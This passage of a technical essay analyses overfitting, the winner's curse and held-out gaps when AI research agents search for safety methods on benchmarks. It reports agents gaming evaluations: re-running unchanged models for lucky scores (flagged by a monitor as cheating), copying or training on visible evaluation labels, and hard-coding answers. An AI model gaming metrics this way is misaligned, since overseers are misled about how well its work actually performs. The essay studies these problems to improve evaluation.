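Requiring a margin reduces the number of lucky improvements. According to Blum and Hardt, the version of the Ladder that sets its own step size amounts to a significance test at roughly the 0.15 level. At that level, about one in seven methods that are no better would still pass a single comparison. A stricter margin lets fewer of them through but also hides more real gains, and on a 200-item benchmark many real gains are only a few points.

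One-bit replies can hide partial progress on a suite of several benchmarks. If the replies were based on the geometric mean that Chen and colleagues used, an agent that had fixed four benchmarks out of five would receive only "not improved", because the fifth would keep the mean at zero. Separate scores for each benchmark would show the agent which ones it still had to fix, but would also give it more information to exploit.

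*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) tested how feedback affects overfitting by attacking four language-model benchmarks, each made up of several tasks. The attacker submitted thousands of random rules for sending each question to one of two models, then combined the successful rules by majority vote. In one condition, it saw a score only when a rule set a new overall record. In the other, it saw a rule's scores on every task unless an earlier rule had done at least as well on all tasks and better on one. The combined rule ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 48.5% of trials with overall records and 95.2% with task scores.

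On one of the benchmarks, requiring a margin of half a point cut the rate from 56.0% to 8.4% with overall records, but only from 93.2% to 66.8% with task scores. The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, far more than a typical safety search. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. Still, the results are a reason to give agents separate task scores only on data whose scores nobody will rely on.

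### Choosing a budget

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019) describes a tool that chooses test-set sizes in roughly this way. It calculates how many labelled examples a test needs from the error a team can tolerate, the reliability the team wants and what its developers will learn from each result. In a trial with eight successive versions of a model, the tool could guarantee an error of at most 2 points when the developers got no direct feedback. With fully adaptive feedback, the same guarantee would have needed more than 6,000 labels, so the team had to accept a limit of 2.2 points.

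Researchers can do the same for a search by AI agents:

1. **Decide which score people will rely on, and how large an error is tolerable.** A 10-point error may be acceptable for a gain of 40 points, but not for a gain of 12.
2. **Count the independent items.** Chen and colleagues counted the underlying scenarios in a benchmark built from templates, not every reworded copy. Fifty scenarios in four wordings each count as 50 items, not 200.
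3. **Choose the form of feedback and calculate the budget.** Let n be the number of items, ε the tolerated error, δ the accepted chance of a larger error, and A = 2nε². Rearranging the bounds for repeated scoring gives these limits:

- For k methods fixed in advance, k ≤ (δ/2) e^A.
- For T one-bit replies with at most K improvements, (T − 1 choose K − 1) ≤ (δ/2K) e^A.
- For k full scores, k ≤ (A − ln(2/δ)) / ln(n + 1).

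4. **Apply the budget to everyone together.** It covers all agents that share results, earlier runs whose notes they can read, and researchers who see the scores and then change the search.

The table gives the resulting budgets for δ = 5% and at most seven improvements. The last column shows roughly how many full scores a voting attack on yes/no questions would need to inflate the result by more than the tolerated error.

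| Items | Tolerated error | Full scores | One-bit replies | Methods fixed in advance | Voting attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 points | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 200 | 15 points | 1 | 9 | 202 | 47 |
| 1,000 | 10 points | 2 | 36 | 12 million | 100 |
| 5,000 | 5 points | 2 | 79 | 1.8 billion | 124 |

A zero means that no search using that feedback, with up to seven improvements in the one-bit case, can meet the tolerance. For full scores, the guaranteed budget is far below the number of queries at which a known attack succeeds. With 1,000 items and a 10-point tolerance, the guarantee covers two queries, and the attack succeeds at about 100. Whether 50 queries are safe depends on how the agents use the scores, which no formula can determine in advance.

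Because the budgets are much larger for methods fixed in advance, splitting the data may be better than rationing queries. Suppose a team has 1,000 jailbreak prompts and expects about 150 queries. If it uses all the prompts for one-bit replies and allows at most seven improvements, it can guarantee the final score to within 12.0 points. It could instead give the agents full scores on 600 prompts, with no limit on queries, and keep the other 400 for choosing among the three leading methods. The scores on those 400 would be accurate to within 7.7 points, however many queries the agents had made on the other 600.

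## The winner's curse when the best of many methods is chosen

The bounds on repeated scoring limit how much a score can differ from the true value in either direction. The top score on a leaderboard is usually too high, even if nobody cheats and no method overfits. This bias comes from picking the highest of several noisy scores and is called the winner's curse.

The term "winner's curse" comes from auctions. When contractors bid for a job, the lowest bid often comes from a firm that underestimated its costs, so the winner tends to lose money. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed the same effect in decision analysis: the option with the highest estimated value is worth less than its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased.

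*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof. Let v be a method's score and μ its true quality. Let w be the method with the highest score and b the method with the highest true quality.

1. Method w won, so v_w ≥ v_b.
2. Method b is truly best, so μ_w ≤ μ_b.
3. Together these give μ_w − v_w ≤ μ_b − v_b.

The right-hand side averages zero, because b's score is unbiased and b was not chosen for its score. The left-hand side therefore averages zero or less, and exactly zero only if the truly best method always wins.

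### Equally good methods

The bias is easiest to calculate when all the methods are equally good, so that only luck separates them. Suppose k methods have the same true quality and independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. Measured in units of σ, the largest error is below x only if all k errors are, which has probability Φ(x)^k. Differentiating gives the density of the largest error, and averaging x over that density gives its expected value:

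E_k = k ∫ x Φ(x)^(k−1) φ(x) dx

Here φ is the normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution. The formula above is a special case of the one in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). For 150 methods, E_k is about 2.65. On a 200-item benchmark where every method truly scores 50%, σ is 3.5 percentage points, so the winner appears about 9.4 points better than it is.

| Methods compared | E_k | Expected bias, 200 items |
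|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.0 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 3.0 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.1 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.4 points |
| 30 | 2.04 | 7.2 points |
| 150 | 2.65 | 9.4 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 11.5 points |

Trying ten methods produces more than half the bias that trying 150 does, so a short search is still subject to the winner's curse. Adding items reduces the bias more than trying fewer methods does, since four times as many items would halve every figure in the last column.

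### When some methods really are better

In a real search, part of the winner's lead is deserved. Suppose that the methods' true qualities are themselves normally distributed, with standard deviation τ. The scores then have a variance of τ² + σ², and the winner's expected lead over the average method is

E_k √(τ² + σ²)

The share of this lead that is expected to be real is

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If the methods' true effects and the measurement noise each have a standard deviation of 3.5 points (τ = σ = 3.5), the scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the top scorer of 150 methods leads the average by about 13.2 points. Half of that lead, 6.6 points, is real and the other half is luck. The truly best method would be 9.4 points above average, so choosing the top scorer instead loses 2.8 points of real performance.

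| True spread | Winner's lead | Real | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0 | 9.4 points | 0 | 9.4 |
| τ = σ/2 | 10.5 points | 2.1 | 8.4 |
| τ = σ | 13.2 points | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| τ = 2σ | 21.0 points | 16.8 | 4.2 |

The bias falls slowly as the real differences between options grow. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options with evenly spaced true values. According to their 2007 correction, the expected disappointment is 0.85σ if the options are equal and 0.54σ if neighbouring options are one σ apart. The original paper understated the second figure as 0.22σ. Even when neighbouring options are one σ apart, the best option is chosen only 73% of the time.

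In this model, trying more methods never makes the winner worse on average, although its score rises faster than its quality. In practice, tuning can make the chosen method worse. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, tuned a classifier's settings on 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples each. The cross-validation error they were minimising kept falling, but the true error began to rise after about 30 to 40 steps, because later steps fitted peculiarities of the sample. This rise reflects overfitting through adaptive search as well as the winner's curse, and both depend on a noisy score. Cawley and Talbot therefore argue that low variance is at least as important as lack of bias in a score used for selection.

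### Shared test items

The calculation so far treats the methods' errors as independent. In practice, every method faces the same test items, and if these happen to be easy, all the scores are too high. An error that all methods share cannot help one of them win. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, only the unshared part contributes to the bias, which becomes

E_k σ √(1 − ρ)

Measuring how much the methods disagree is often simpler. If two equally good methods give different results on a fraction d of the n items, then σ√(1 − ρ) equals √(d/(2n)). With 200 items, 150 equally good methods and 20% disagreement between any two of them, the bias is 2.65 × 2.2 = 5.9 points instead of 9.4. With 10% disagreement, it is 4.2 points.

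The error that all the methods share averages zero over many possible benchmarks, but on any one benchmark it may raise or lower all the scores together. Comparing the methods with each other won't reveal this error, but measuring the untrained model on the same items cancels some of it.

Similarity between methods can make the winner's curse smaller or larger. *The Optimizer's Curse* notes that correlated estimates shrink the effect, while correlated true values increase it. Research agents tend to produce methods with both. Chen and colleagues found that 98% of the methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of those for power seeking used preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Variants of one recipe probably make many of the same errors, so each has less chance of getting ahead by luck. But their true quality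 is probably similar too, so luck may still decide which one wins.

Averaged over the ten failures that Chen and colleagues studied, the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of the run. In most runs the agents later settled on a single mechanism. The winner's curse therefore matters most late in a search, when gains are most likely to include a large share of luck.

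### Luck in the August 2026 study

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the best of their roughly 150 scores is biased upward, and this bias favours the agents in the comparison with human researchers. The humans submitted between one and seven ideas per failure, and each idea was trained with three random seeds. If all the methods and ideas had been equally good, the best of 150 would still have beaten the best of seven by about 1.3 standard deviations, or 4.6 points on a 200-item benchmark.

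That is far too small to explain the gap on jailbreaks, where the agents' best method closed 67% of the headroom and the best human idea closed 10%. The sycophancy result, 26% against 12%, is less clear because the overall score is a geometric mean, which magnifies noise in a method's weakest result. The agents' best method closed 67.7% and 33.3% of the headroom on two of the three benchmarks, so its overall score implies about 8% on the third. If that benchmark had 200 items and a starting score of 50%, the standard error of the 8% would be 7 points. A result one standard error lower would have cut the overall score to about 13%, and one standard error higher would have raised it to about 33%. Luck on one benchmark could therefore account for much of the agents' lead on sycophancy.

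Luck can also help a method pass a pass/fail check. When agents trained a 72-billion-parameter model against ten safety dimensions at once, one check rejected any model that refused harmless requests too readily. A judge rated this over-refusal from 1 to 10, and a model failed if the 95% interval for its average rating was entirely above 1.005. The winner's interval began at 1.004. All 12 rejected models with higher safety scores than the winner failed this check, and some also failed others. If safer-looking models also tend to refuse more, a search for the highest safety score will end near the limit, where measurement error determines which models pass. The winner's true over-refusal is then likely to be somewhat worse than measured.

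Some agents re-ran an unchanged model to try to get a better score by chance. These re-runs account for 26 of the 39 methods flagged as cheating. One re-run, of a method that was already effective, reached the top three on its leaderboard. Chen and colleagues excluded the flagged methods from their reported results.

The monitor counted reporting the best of many seeds or evaluation runs as cheating, but an agent has good reason to try it if the leaderboard keeps each model's highest score. The agent that compared re-running to a lottery concluded that replication was "the rational move". Because the test items stay the same, re-running changes only the error from randomness in the model's answers or the grader's marks. If that error has a standard deviation of one point, the best of five submissions will be about 1.2 points too high on average. Showing the average of all submissions of the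 same model would remove the incentive, and would have done so for the repeated submissions described in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*.

Excluding the re-runs barely reduces the ordinary winner's curse. Only about four methods per search are flagged, and comparing 146 honest methods instead of 150 lowers E_k by about 0.01. An agent that honestly tests 150 small variations gets nearly as many chances at a lucky score as one that deliberately re-runs methods to get one, and no monitor would flag the honest agent.

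### Rescoring on fresh data

The most reliable remedy is to score the winner again on items that were not used to choose it. The new score has to replace the original, because averaging the two would keep half of the original's bias.

The drawback is that the fresh items can't be used to choose the method. Suppose a team has 400 items and τ is again 3.5 points. If it uses all 400 to choose among 150 methods, the winner will truly be about 7.7 points better than the average method but will appear 11.5 points better. If it chooses on 200 items and rescores on the other 200, the winner will truly be only about 6.6 points better, a loss of about one point, but its new score will be right on average, with a standard error of 3.5 points.

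Rescoring several finalists and keeping the best reintroduces a smaller winner's curse. With three equally good finalists, 200 selection items and independent errors, the highest selection score is too high by 0.85 × 3.5 = 3.0 points on average. The bias falls to 1.9 points if any two finalists disagree on only 20% of the 200 items, and to 2.1 points if errors are independent but there are 400 items. These biases are much smaller than 9.4 points because there are three candidates instead of 150, but they still matter when a claimed gain is only a few points.

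A separate final set removes this remaining bias. A team without enough data for one can instead pick its winner by development score alone, as Chen and colleagues did for their claim about the hidden benchmarks, but then it can't find out if its second or third method is better.

### Repeated seeds

Training each method with several seeds and averaging the scores reduces the random error from training and grading, but not the error from the choice of test items. Suppose the choice of items contributes an error of 3.5 points and the training seed another 3 points. With 150 equally good methods and one seed each, the expected bias in the winner's score is 12.3 points. With three seeds each, it falls to 10.4 points, and adding more seeds cannot bring it below 9.4.

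At 30 minutes per training run, 150 methods take 75 GPU-hours with one seed each and 225 with three. Re-running only the finalists takes far less compute, but it works only if the new scores replace the original ones.

### Shrinkage

Shrinkage corrects the winner's score without any new data, by moving it towards the average of all the scores. If m is that average and v is a method's score, the estimate of its true quality is

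m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (v − m)

If the average score is 50%, the winning score is 63% and τ = σ, the estimate is 56.5%. The team can work out σ from the number of items and the variation between repeated runs, then subtract σ² from the variance of the scores to estimate τ². If the scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and σ is 3.5, τ is also about 3.5.

Smith and Winkler recommend such a Bayesian adjustment. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that the adjustment removes the bias if the assumed distribution of true quality is correct, and that choosing by the adjusted estimates is at least as good, on average, as choosing by the raw scores. The adjustment can change which method is chosen when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose method A scores 64% on 50 items and method B scores 60% on 400. With the same average and τ as before, A's estimate shrinks to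 52.8% and B's to 56.7%, so the adjusted estimates favor B.

If the assumed distribution of true scores is too wide, the estimate shrinks too little and some of the bias remains. The methods an agent tries also don't come from one stable population, since early failures score lower on average than late refinements of a good method. Pooling them all lowers the mean m and inflates the spread τ. Shrinking each score towards the average for similar methods would make more sense.

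The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) describes a 2007 paper in which the post's author, together with Rogard and Lu, tested hierarchical Bayes and a parametric bootstrap. Hierarchical Bayes is a form of shrinkage that also estimates the distribution from the data. For a leaderboard, the bootstrap would simulate many searches from a fitted model, measure how much the simulated winners' scores exceed their true quality, and subtract the average excess from the real winner's score. This also takes little compute, but it depends on the fitted model in the same way.

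### Intervals that allow for selection

An ordinary 95% interval around a winning score of 63% on 200 items runs from about 56% to 70%. This interval doesn't account for the method having been picked for its high score. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) develops estimates and intervals that do, without assuming how the methods' true quality is distributed.

Their conditional approach accounts for the winner having beaten the other methods. If the runner-up scored 61%, the winner's score had to be higher, so it follows a normal curve truncated below 61%. The median-unbiased estimate is the true quality that would make the winner's observed score of 63% the median of this truncated curve. This estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. With independent errors of 3.5 points, it is 59.8%, with a 95% interval from about 39% to 70%.

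The correction depends heavily on the runner-up's score. If the runner-up had scored 50%, the estimate would stay at almost exactly 63%. If it had scored 62.5%, one item behind the winner, the estimate would fall to about 46%, below the average of all the methods in the example. Near-ties are common when an agent tests many variants of one recipe, so the conditional interval will often be too wide to be useful.

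A projection interval avoids this by making the margin wide enough to cover all 150 methods at once, whichever one wins. The interval is still centred on the inflated score, but its margin grows from 1.96σ to 3.58σ, so it runs from about 50% to 76%. Andrews and colleagues also give a hybrid interval, which combines the two approaches and performs better than existing alternatives when an interval only has to be valid on average over the methods that might have won.

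These intervals need no new items or training runs, but they need a good estimate of how the scores' errors vary together. They also assume a fixed list of candidates, so they don't account for adaptive reuse.

### Repeating the search

Cawley and Talbot recommend treating selection as part of the method being evaluated. In nested cross-validation, researchers split the data several ways, repeat the whole selection process on each split, and test each winner on the part left out. This measures how well the search procedure works on average, rather than how good any one winner is.

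For research agents, that means running the search again from the beginning. Chen and colleagues put the model usage cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, excluding GPUs. Five repetitions would cost about $4,800. That may be worthwhile for a claim about automated research in general, but a developer who wants to know whether one chosen method is safe would learn more by spending the money on fresh test items.

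## How large the gap has been in practice

Most measurements of the held-out gap come from agents doing general machine-learning research rather than safety research. Many of the tasks come from Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests. Each contest has a fixed metric and a test set whose answers entrants never see, so researchers can check an agent's final choice against data it did not use in its search.

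### Kaggle contests

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, ran agents on 22 of these contests, with 24 hours for each attempt. The agents scored their own solutions by five-fold cross-validation, in which they split the labelled data into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and averaged the scores over all five rotations. Picking the final submission by test score instead of validation score would have raised the medal rate (the share of attempts good enough for at least a bronze medal) by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the search algorithm. That is more than the 8.1 points by which the paper's best new agent beat the previous record (47.7% against 39.6%).

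Overfitting may not explain all of this loss. The perfect choice is based on the same test scores that determine the medals, so it benefits from luck on that test set. If an agent had 20 equally good solutions with independent test errors, the highest test score would be about 1.9 standard deviations above the average. Choosing by validation score would not raise the expected test score, so there would be a gap even if no solution had overfitted.

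Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, tried to reduce the loss with a protocol they call Hidden Consistent Evaluation. Before each search, they divided the labelled data at random:

- **80% for training.** The agents can read these examples and their labels.
- **10% for the search.** The agents see each solution's score on this part but not the labels, which makes it a development set.
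- **10% for the final choice.** Its scores reach neither the agents nor the search, so it is a selection set.

Kaggle's own test set serves as the final set. Every solution faces the same split, and a separate program computes the scores.

The researchers ran the system three times on each of 30 contests, for 72 hours on eight GPUs. They measured percentile rank, an agent's simulated position on the contest leaderboard, from 0 for last place to 100 for first. For comparison, they also ran a version in which the agents chose their own validation splits and reported their own scores:

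| | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the protocol | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Without it | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

The paper's text attributes 13.0 points to the protocol at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72 hours, but its table implies 15.0 and 19.7. Each average has a standard error of about 4 points, so the discrepancy does not affect the conclusion.

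With the protocol, the agents' final choice ranked about 4 points below the best possible choice at 24 hours, and the gap was slightly smaller at 72 hours. This gap can't be compared directly with the earlier loss of 9–13 points, because the earlier figure is a difference in medal rates and the two studies used different contests and language models.

### Overfitting or noisy evaluation

Toledo and colleagues described the loss they found as systematic overfitting, but Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that noisy evaluation caused most of the trouble in such experiments. When each solution gets its own validation split, a mediocre solution can win because its split happened to be easy. Bugs add to the problem, and in one case faulty evaluation code produced a perfect validation score regardless of the data, which no later solution could beat.

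Without the protocol, performance stopped improving after 24 hours, as earlier work had found. With it, performance kept rising. Choosing the submission by its score on the search set, which the agents had been trying to raise, gave nearly the same results as choosing it by its score on the unseen selection set, and test performance still rose throughout. The paper argues that if the agents had been fitting their solutions to the search set, choosing on that set should have made test performance fall over time.

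The last comparison is the most informative because it changes only the data used for the final choice. It also weakens the paper's earlier claim that using one validation set for both the search and the final choice inevitably leads to overfitting, since the reuse did very little harm in these contests.

Rising test performance does not rule out overfitting. Suppose a search raises the development score from 80% to 90% while true accuracy rises from 78% to 84%. The solution has improved, but the gap has grown from 2 points to 6. Ruling out a growing gap would require comparing the development and test scores of the same solutions over time.

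The protocol's large benefit is also hard to attribute to noise alone, because the protocol fixes the split, hides the labels, takes scoring away from the agents and separates the final choice from the search. Hiding the labels would help if noise were the problem, because it comes with a fixed, external score, but it would help just as much if the agents had been training on validation examples or tuning to them. Testing two more versions of the protocol, one with a fixed split but visible labels and one with changing splits but external scoring, would separate these explanations.

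The results at three hours favour the researchers' view that long searches were not overfitting to the validation data. The protocol's gain was already 16.5 points by then, close to its gain at 24 hours. Self-reported scores were unreliable from early on, whether because of noise, bugs or agents gaming the metric. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that true overfitting could still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

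A lucky split and a method tuned to particular items both count toward D − D*, the part of the gap that would disappear on fresh items of the same kind. The dispute matters because the two have different remedies. Fixing the split and adding items reduce noise, while hiding data and limiting feedback reduce adaptation to the items.

### Research tasks with one final test

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 18 research problems instead of contests. Seven concern robustness, privacy, fairness or unlearning (making a model forget particular data). One is to improve a defence against poisoned training images, and another is to make it harder to tell which examples a model was trained on.

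Six agents attempted each problem three times, for 324 runs. All used GPT-5.4 and had 100 steps, each of which ran the validation command once. The agents saw only validation results. At the end, the researchers tested the version with the best validation score on held-out data, once. They measured gains as a fraction of the distance between the worst and best possible scores, so raising accuracy from 60% to 75% counts as a gain of 0.15.

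| Agent | Mean test gain | Mean absolute gap | Gap as share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | 0.193 | 0.025 | 13% |
| Autoresearch | 0.192 | 0.033 | 17% |
| AIDE | 0.178 | 0.027 | 15% |
| OpenEvolve | 0.151 | 0.045 | 30% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 0.132 | 0.036 | 27% |
| AIRA | 0.132 | 0.040 | 30% |

The absolute gap between validation and test gains ignores which is larger, so it does not measure overfitting by itself. If two methods each gain 0.20 on validation data, and one gains 0.16 on test data while the other gains 0.24, their average absolute gap is 0.04 but their average signed gap is zero. Chance alone can produce gaps of this size. If a method has a true accuracy of 50%, its scores on validation and test sets of 200 items each will differ by about 4 percentage points on average.

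An appendix defines the signed gap as the validation gain minus the test gain, but the paper's tables report only absolute values. According to the appendix, a positive gap indicates overfitting and a negative gap indicates that the test data are harder. The explanation for negative gaps seems backwards, since a negative gap means that the method gained more on the test data. A positive gap doesn't always indicate overfitting either. In one problem, the test images reverse the usual link between a digit's colour and its label, so a method could do worse there without having overfitted.

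The scoring can also hide overfitting. Zou and colleagues count any test result below the starting point as a gain of zero. A method that gains 0.03 on validation data but loses 0.10 on test data therefore has a recorded gap of 0.03 instead of 0.13.

The averages combine easy and hard problems, on which the results differed greatly. The researchers split the 18 problems into nine where improvements were easy to find and nine where they were rare. Autoresearch, which keeps a change only if the validation score rises, gained 0.349 on the easier group, with an absolute gap of 0.044. On the harder group, it gained only 0.035, with an absolute gap of 0.023, about two thirds of the gain. Even a small gap can therefore cast doubt on an improvement if the improvement is also small. Six of the seven problems on robustness, privacy, fairness and unlearning were in the easier group.

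### Score-only access and direct access

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* provides better evidence about overfitting because it splits most of its evaluation data at random into equal validation and held-out halves. Any systematic difference between the two scores must come from the search. On eight datasets, Claude agents made as many as several hundred attempts and saw only a validation score for each model. The two scores stayed close throughout, with no sign of overfitting. In the runs with one-bit feedback, the gaps on the five classification datasets ranged from 0.0 to 1.9 percentage points.

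The researchers then tried to cause overfitting. They let the agents read the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score whatever the consequences. On five of the eight datasets, they also shrank the validation set, in one case from 5,000 images to 200, and on two of those five they added wrong labels. They recorded a checkpoint each time an agent set a new best score. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result, in relative terms. For example, 90% accuracy on validation data and 80% on held-out data is a relative gap of 12.5%.

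In every task, the agents eventually trained on the validation data, some by fine-tuning on it directly and others by mixing it into the training set. The experiment changed access, instructions and often the amount of data together, so it does not show how much each contributed. Still, the same kind of agent produced almost no gap or a very large one, depending on the setup.

Agents can exploit labels they can read even without such an extreme instruction. *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on a small task based on census data, with 600 training examples and 200 labelled evaluation examples. After each attempt, a simulated user reported the score and asked for an improvement. In all ten runs, accuracy on the visible evaluation set reached 100%, while accuracy on 200 hidden examples averaged about 81%. GPT-5.4 first exploited the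 labels after 1.4 rounds on average and Claude after 3.6.

The researchers then ran 13 models on 34 larger tasks and found exploitation in 403 of 1,326 runs. The agents mostly copied the evaluation labels or trained on them. Exploitation was more common in more capable models, with a rank correlation of 0.77 over the first five rounds. In a separate experiment, an explicit instruction not to exploit the labels cut the exploitation rate from 100% to 8.3%, but hiding the labels is still safer.

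### Rebuilding a method from a short description

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* also introduces a test for overfitting that needs no further held-out data:

1. A search agent develops a model using validation scores.
2. A second agent reads the records of the search and describes the winning method in at most 32, 64 or 128 tokens, which are words or parts of words.
3. A fresh agent receives only this description and the training data. It writes its own code and trains a new model.
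4. The researchers compare the two models on the validation set. If the original's score is more than 5% better in relative terms, the method has failed the test.

The test works because a good general method is often easy to describe to an expert. One description of an image classifier listed the network's layers, the learning rate, the batch size and the absence of data augmentation. A model that scores well because it has memorised validation examples is much harder to pass on this way, because a few dozen tokens cannot hold the examples and the fresh agent has no access to them.

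In the ordinary searches, the rebuilt model passed at 38 of 41 checkpoints with 32-token descriptions. When the researchers left the description blank, the fresh agent did only about as well as the search agent's first attempt, so the description must have contained most of what the search agent had learned.

In the searches designed to cause overfitting, with descriptions of 128 tokens, the test gave these results:

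| | Failed the test | Passed the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gap above 10% | 38 | 0 |
| Gap of 10% or less | 6 | 58 |

The test flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints (100% sensitivity) and cleared 58 of the other 64 (91% specificity). The 102 checkpoints are not independent, because they come from only eight tasks and successive checkpoints in one search tend to share much of their method.

False alarms would matter more in a search where overfitting is rare. If 5 of 100 methods had overfitted, a test with the same accuracy would flag all five along with about nine sound ones. The ordinary searches, for example, showed no overfitting, but three checkpoints still failed, apparently because 32 tokens were too few to include necessary details.

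The test's near-perfect sensitivity also applies to blatant cases, in which agents had trained on the validation data. A search that uses only scores may inflate its result by a few points, too little to detect reliably with a 5% threshold.

The mathematical guarantee behind the test is weak too. Counting all possible descriptions, as in the earlier bounds for repeated scoring, gives

ε = √[((B + 1) ln V + ln(2/δ)) / 2n]

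where B is the maximum number of tokens, V is the number of different tokens available, n is the number of validation items and δ is the accepted chance of a larger error. With 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and 95% confidence, the rebuilt model's score is guaranteed to within 19 points on 5,000 items and 95 points on 200. The formula treats every string of tokens as equally likely, although the descriptions use a much narrower technical shorthand, so the true error is probably far smaller. The guarantee also covers only the rebuilt model, not the original.

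Safety researchers could rebuild a winning method from a short description with little time or effort, since the agents in the August 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner already described each method and trained it quickly. Rebuilding it would help show whether its score depended on a lucky training run or on undocumented details of the code, but not whether it worked beyond its benchmark. For example, an instruction to refuse any prompt that opens with a certain phrase fits easily into 32 tokens, and a rebuilt model would exploit that phrase just as well as the original.

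### From large datasets to small safety benchmarks

The gaps under score-only access are small, as they have been for human researchers. In the 2019 study by Recht and colleagues, improvements on the old image tests largely carried over to the new ones. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* also cites a 2019 study by Roelofs and colleagues, who compared public leaderboards with final results on separate data in more than 100 Kaggle contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

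The same paper cites explanations such as the similarity of competing models' predictions, the many possible answers on some tests, and the fact that people search for weaknesses less systematically than a worst-case attacker would. The evidence on automatic tuning is less reassuring. A 2025 reanalysis by Schneider and colleagues found that overfitting from tuning a model's settings is common and usually mild, but sometimes bad enough that the default settings would have worked better.

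Small safety benchmarks lack some of these protections. Errors shrink roughly with the square root of the number of items, so a search that produces a 1-point gap on 5,000 items could produce a gap of about 5 points on a 200-item benchmark. Pass/fail scoring and items built from shared templates can widen the gap further.

A small project shows how hard a gap on limited data is to interpret. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex wrote software to identify which verses of the Quran appear in a speech transcript. At first there was no held-out set, and the scorer printed the correct verses after each mistake. Codex hard-coded between 19 and 41 verse numbers into each of its three final programs, while Claude hard-coded none. The researchers then kept 107 of the 258 recordings out of the search, told both agents about the split, stopped printing the answers and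 isolated each run. No program from the new runs contained memorised verse numbers, but it is unclear which of the four changes mattered most because they were made together.

The second set of runs gave the following errors. A program that does nothing has an error of 2. The gap is the held-out error minus the development error.

| Run | Development error | Held-out error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
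| Claude 1 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.036 |
| Claude 2 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0.055 |
| Claude 3 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0.064 |
| Codex 1 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0.079 |
| Codex 2 | 0.045 | 0.588 | 0.543 |
| Codex 3 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.071 |

Codex's average gap was 0.231, more than four times Claude's 0.052. A single recording accounts for most of the difference. The held-out set contained only two recordings that were not recitations, and the metric added 0.5 for each one that a program failed to reject. Codex made this mistake once, and without that penalty its average gap falls to 0.064.

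Codex also had the lower average held-out error on the main task of finding and separating verses, 0.085 against Claude's 0.121. Its last rounds of tuning lowered the development error without helping on new recordings, but did no visible harm. A team that chose the method with the smallest gap would have picked Claude's first program, although Codex's third program did slightly better on held-out data. The held-out score is therefore the better guide to which method to use, and the gap is useful for judging how far to discount a development score.

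Most of these studies also tested agents on new items from the same source, so their results are little evidence of how large the gap would be with a different attack or model. A safety method has to work in those cases too.

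## What a few held-out models or tasks can show statistically

Researchers who want to know whether a safety method works on new models can usually test only a few of them. Running thousands of prompts on each makes the results look precise, but it doesn't increase the number of models in the sample.

### The unit of replication

The unit of replication is whatever an experiment has to repeat to support its claim. Researchers need many prompts to show that a defence works on one particular model, but many models to show that it works on models in general. Psychologists have long warned against mixing up the two. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) uses their term "fixed-effect fallacy" for studies that treat something that varies at random as fixed.

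Suppose researchers measure a method's average effect over m models, with n separate prompts for each. The variance of that average is

τ² / m + σ² / (mn)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the method's true effect across models, and σ is the standard deviation of its effect across prompts within a model. (In the winner's-curse calculations, τ stood for differences between methods and σ for the error in a score.) Adding prompts shrinks only the second term.

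Let τ be 10 percentage points and σ be 50 points, which is about right if training changes the result on a quarter of the prompts. The standard error of the average effect, in points, is then:

| Prompts per model | 3 models | 5 models | 10 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8.2 | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| 200 | 6.1 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.8 | 4.5 | 3.2 |

With three models, increasing the number of prompts per model from 200 to 10,000 lowers the standard error from 6.1 to 5.8. Spreading the original 600 prompts over 30 models, 20 on each, would lower it to 2.7.

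The 95% interval for three models is even wider than one would expect from these figures. Researchers have to estimate the spread between models from only three results, so they multiply the standard error by 4.3 instead of the usual 1.96. With 200 prompts per model, the interval extends roughly 26 points either side of the average.

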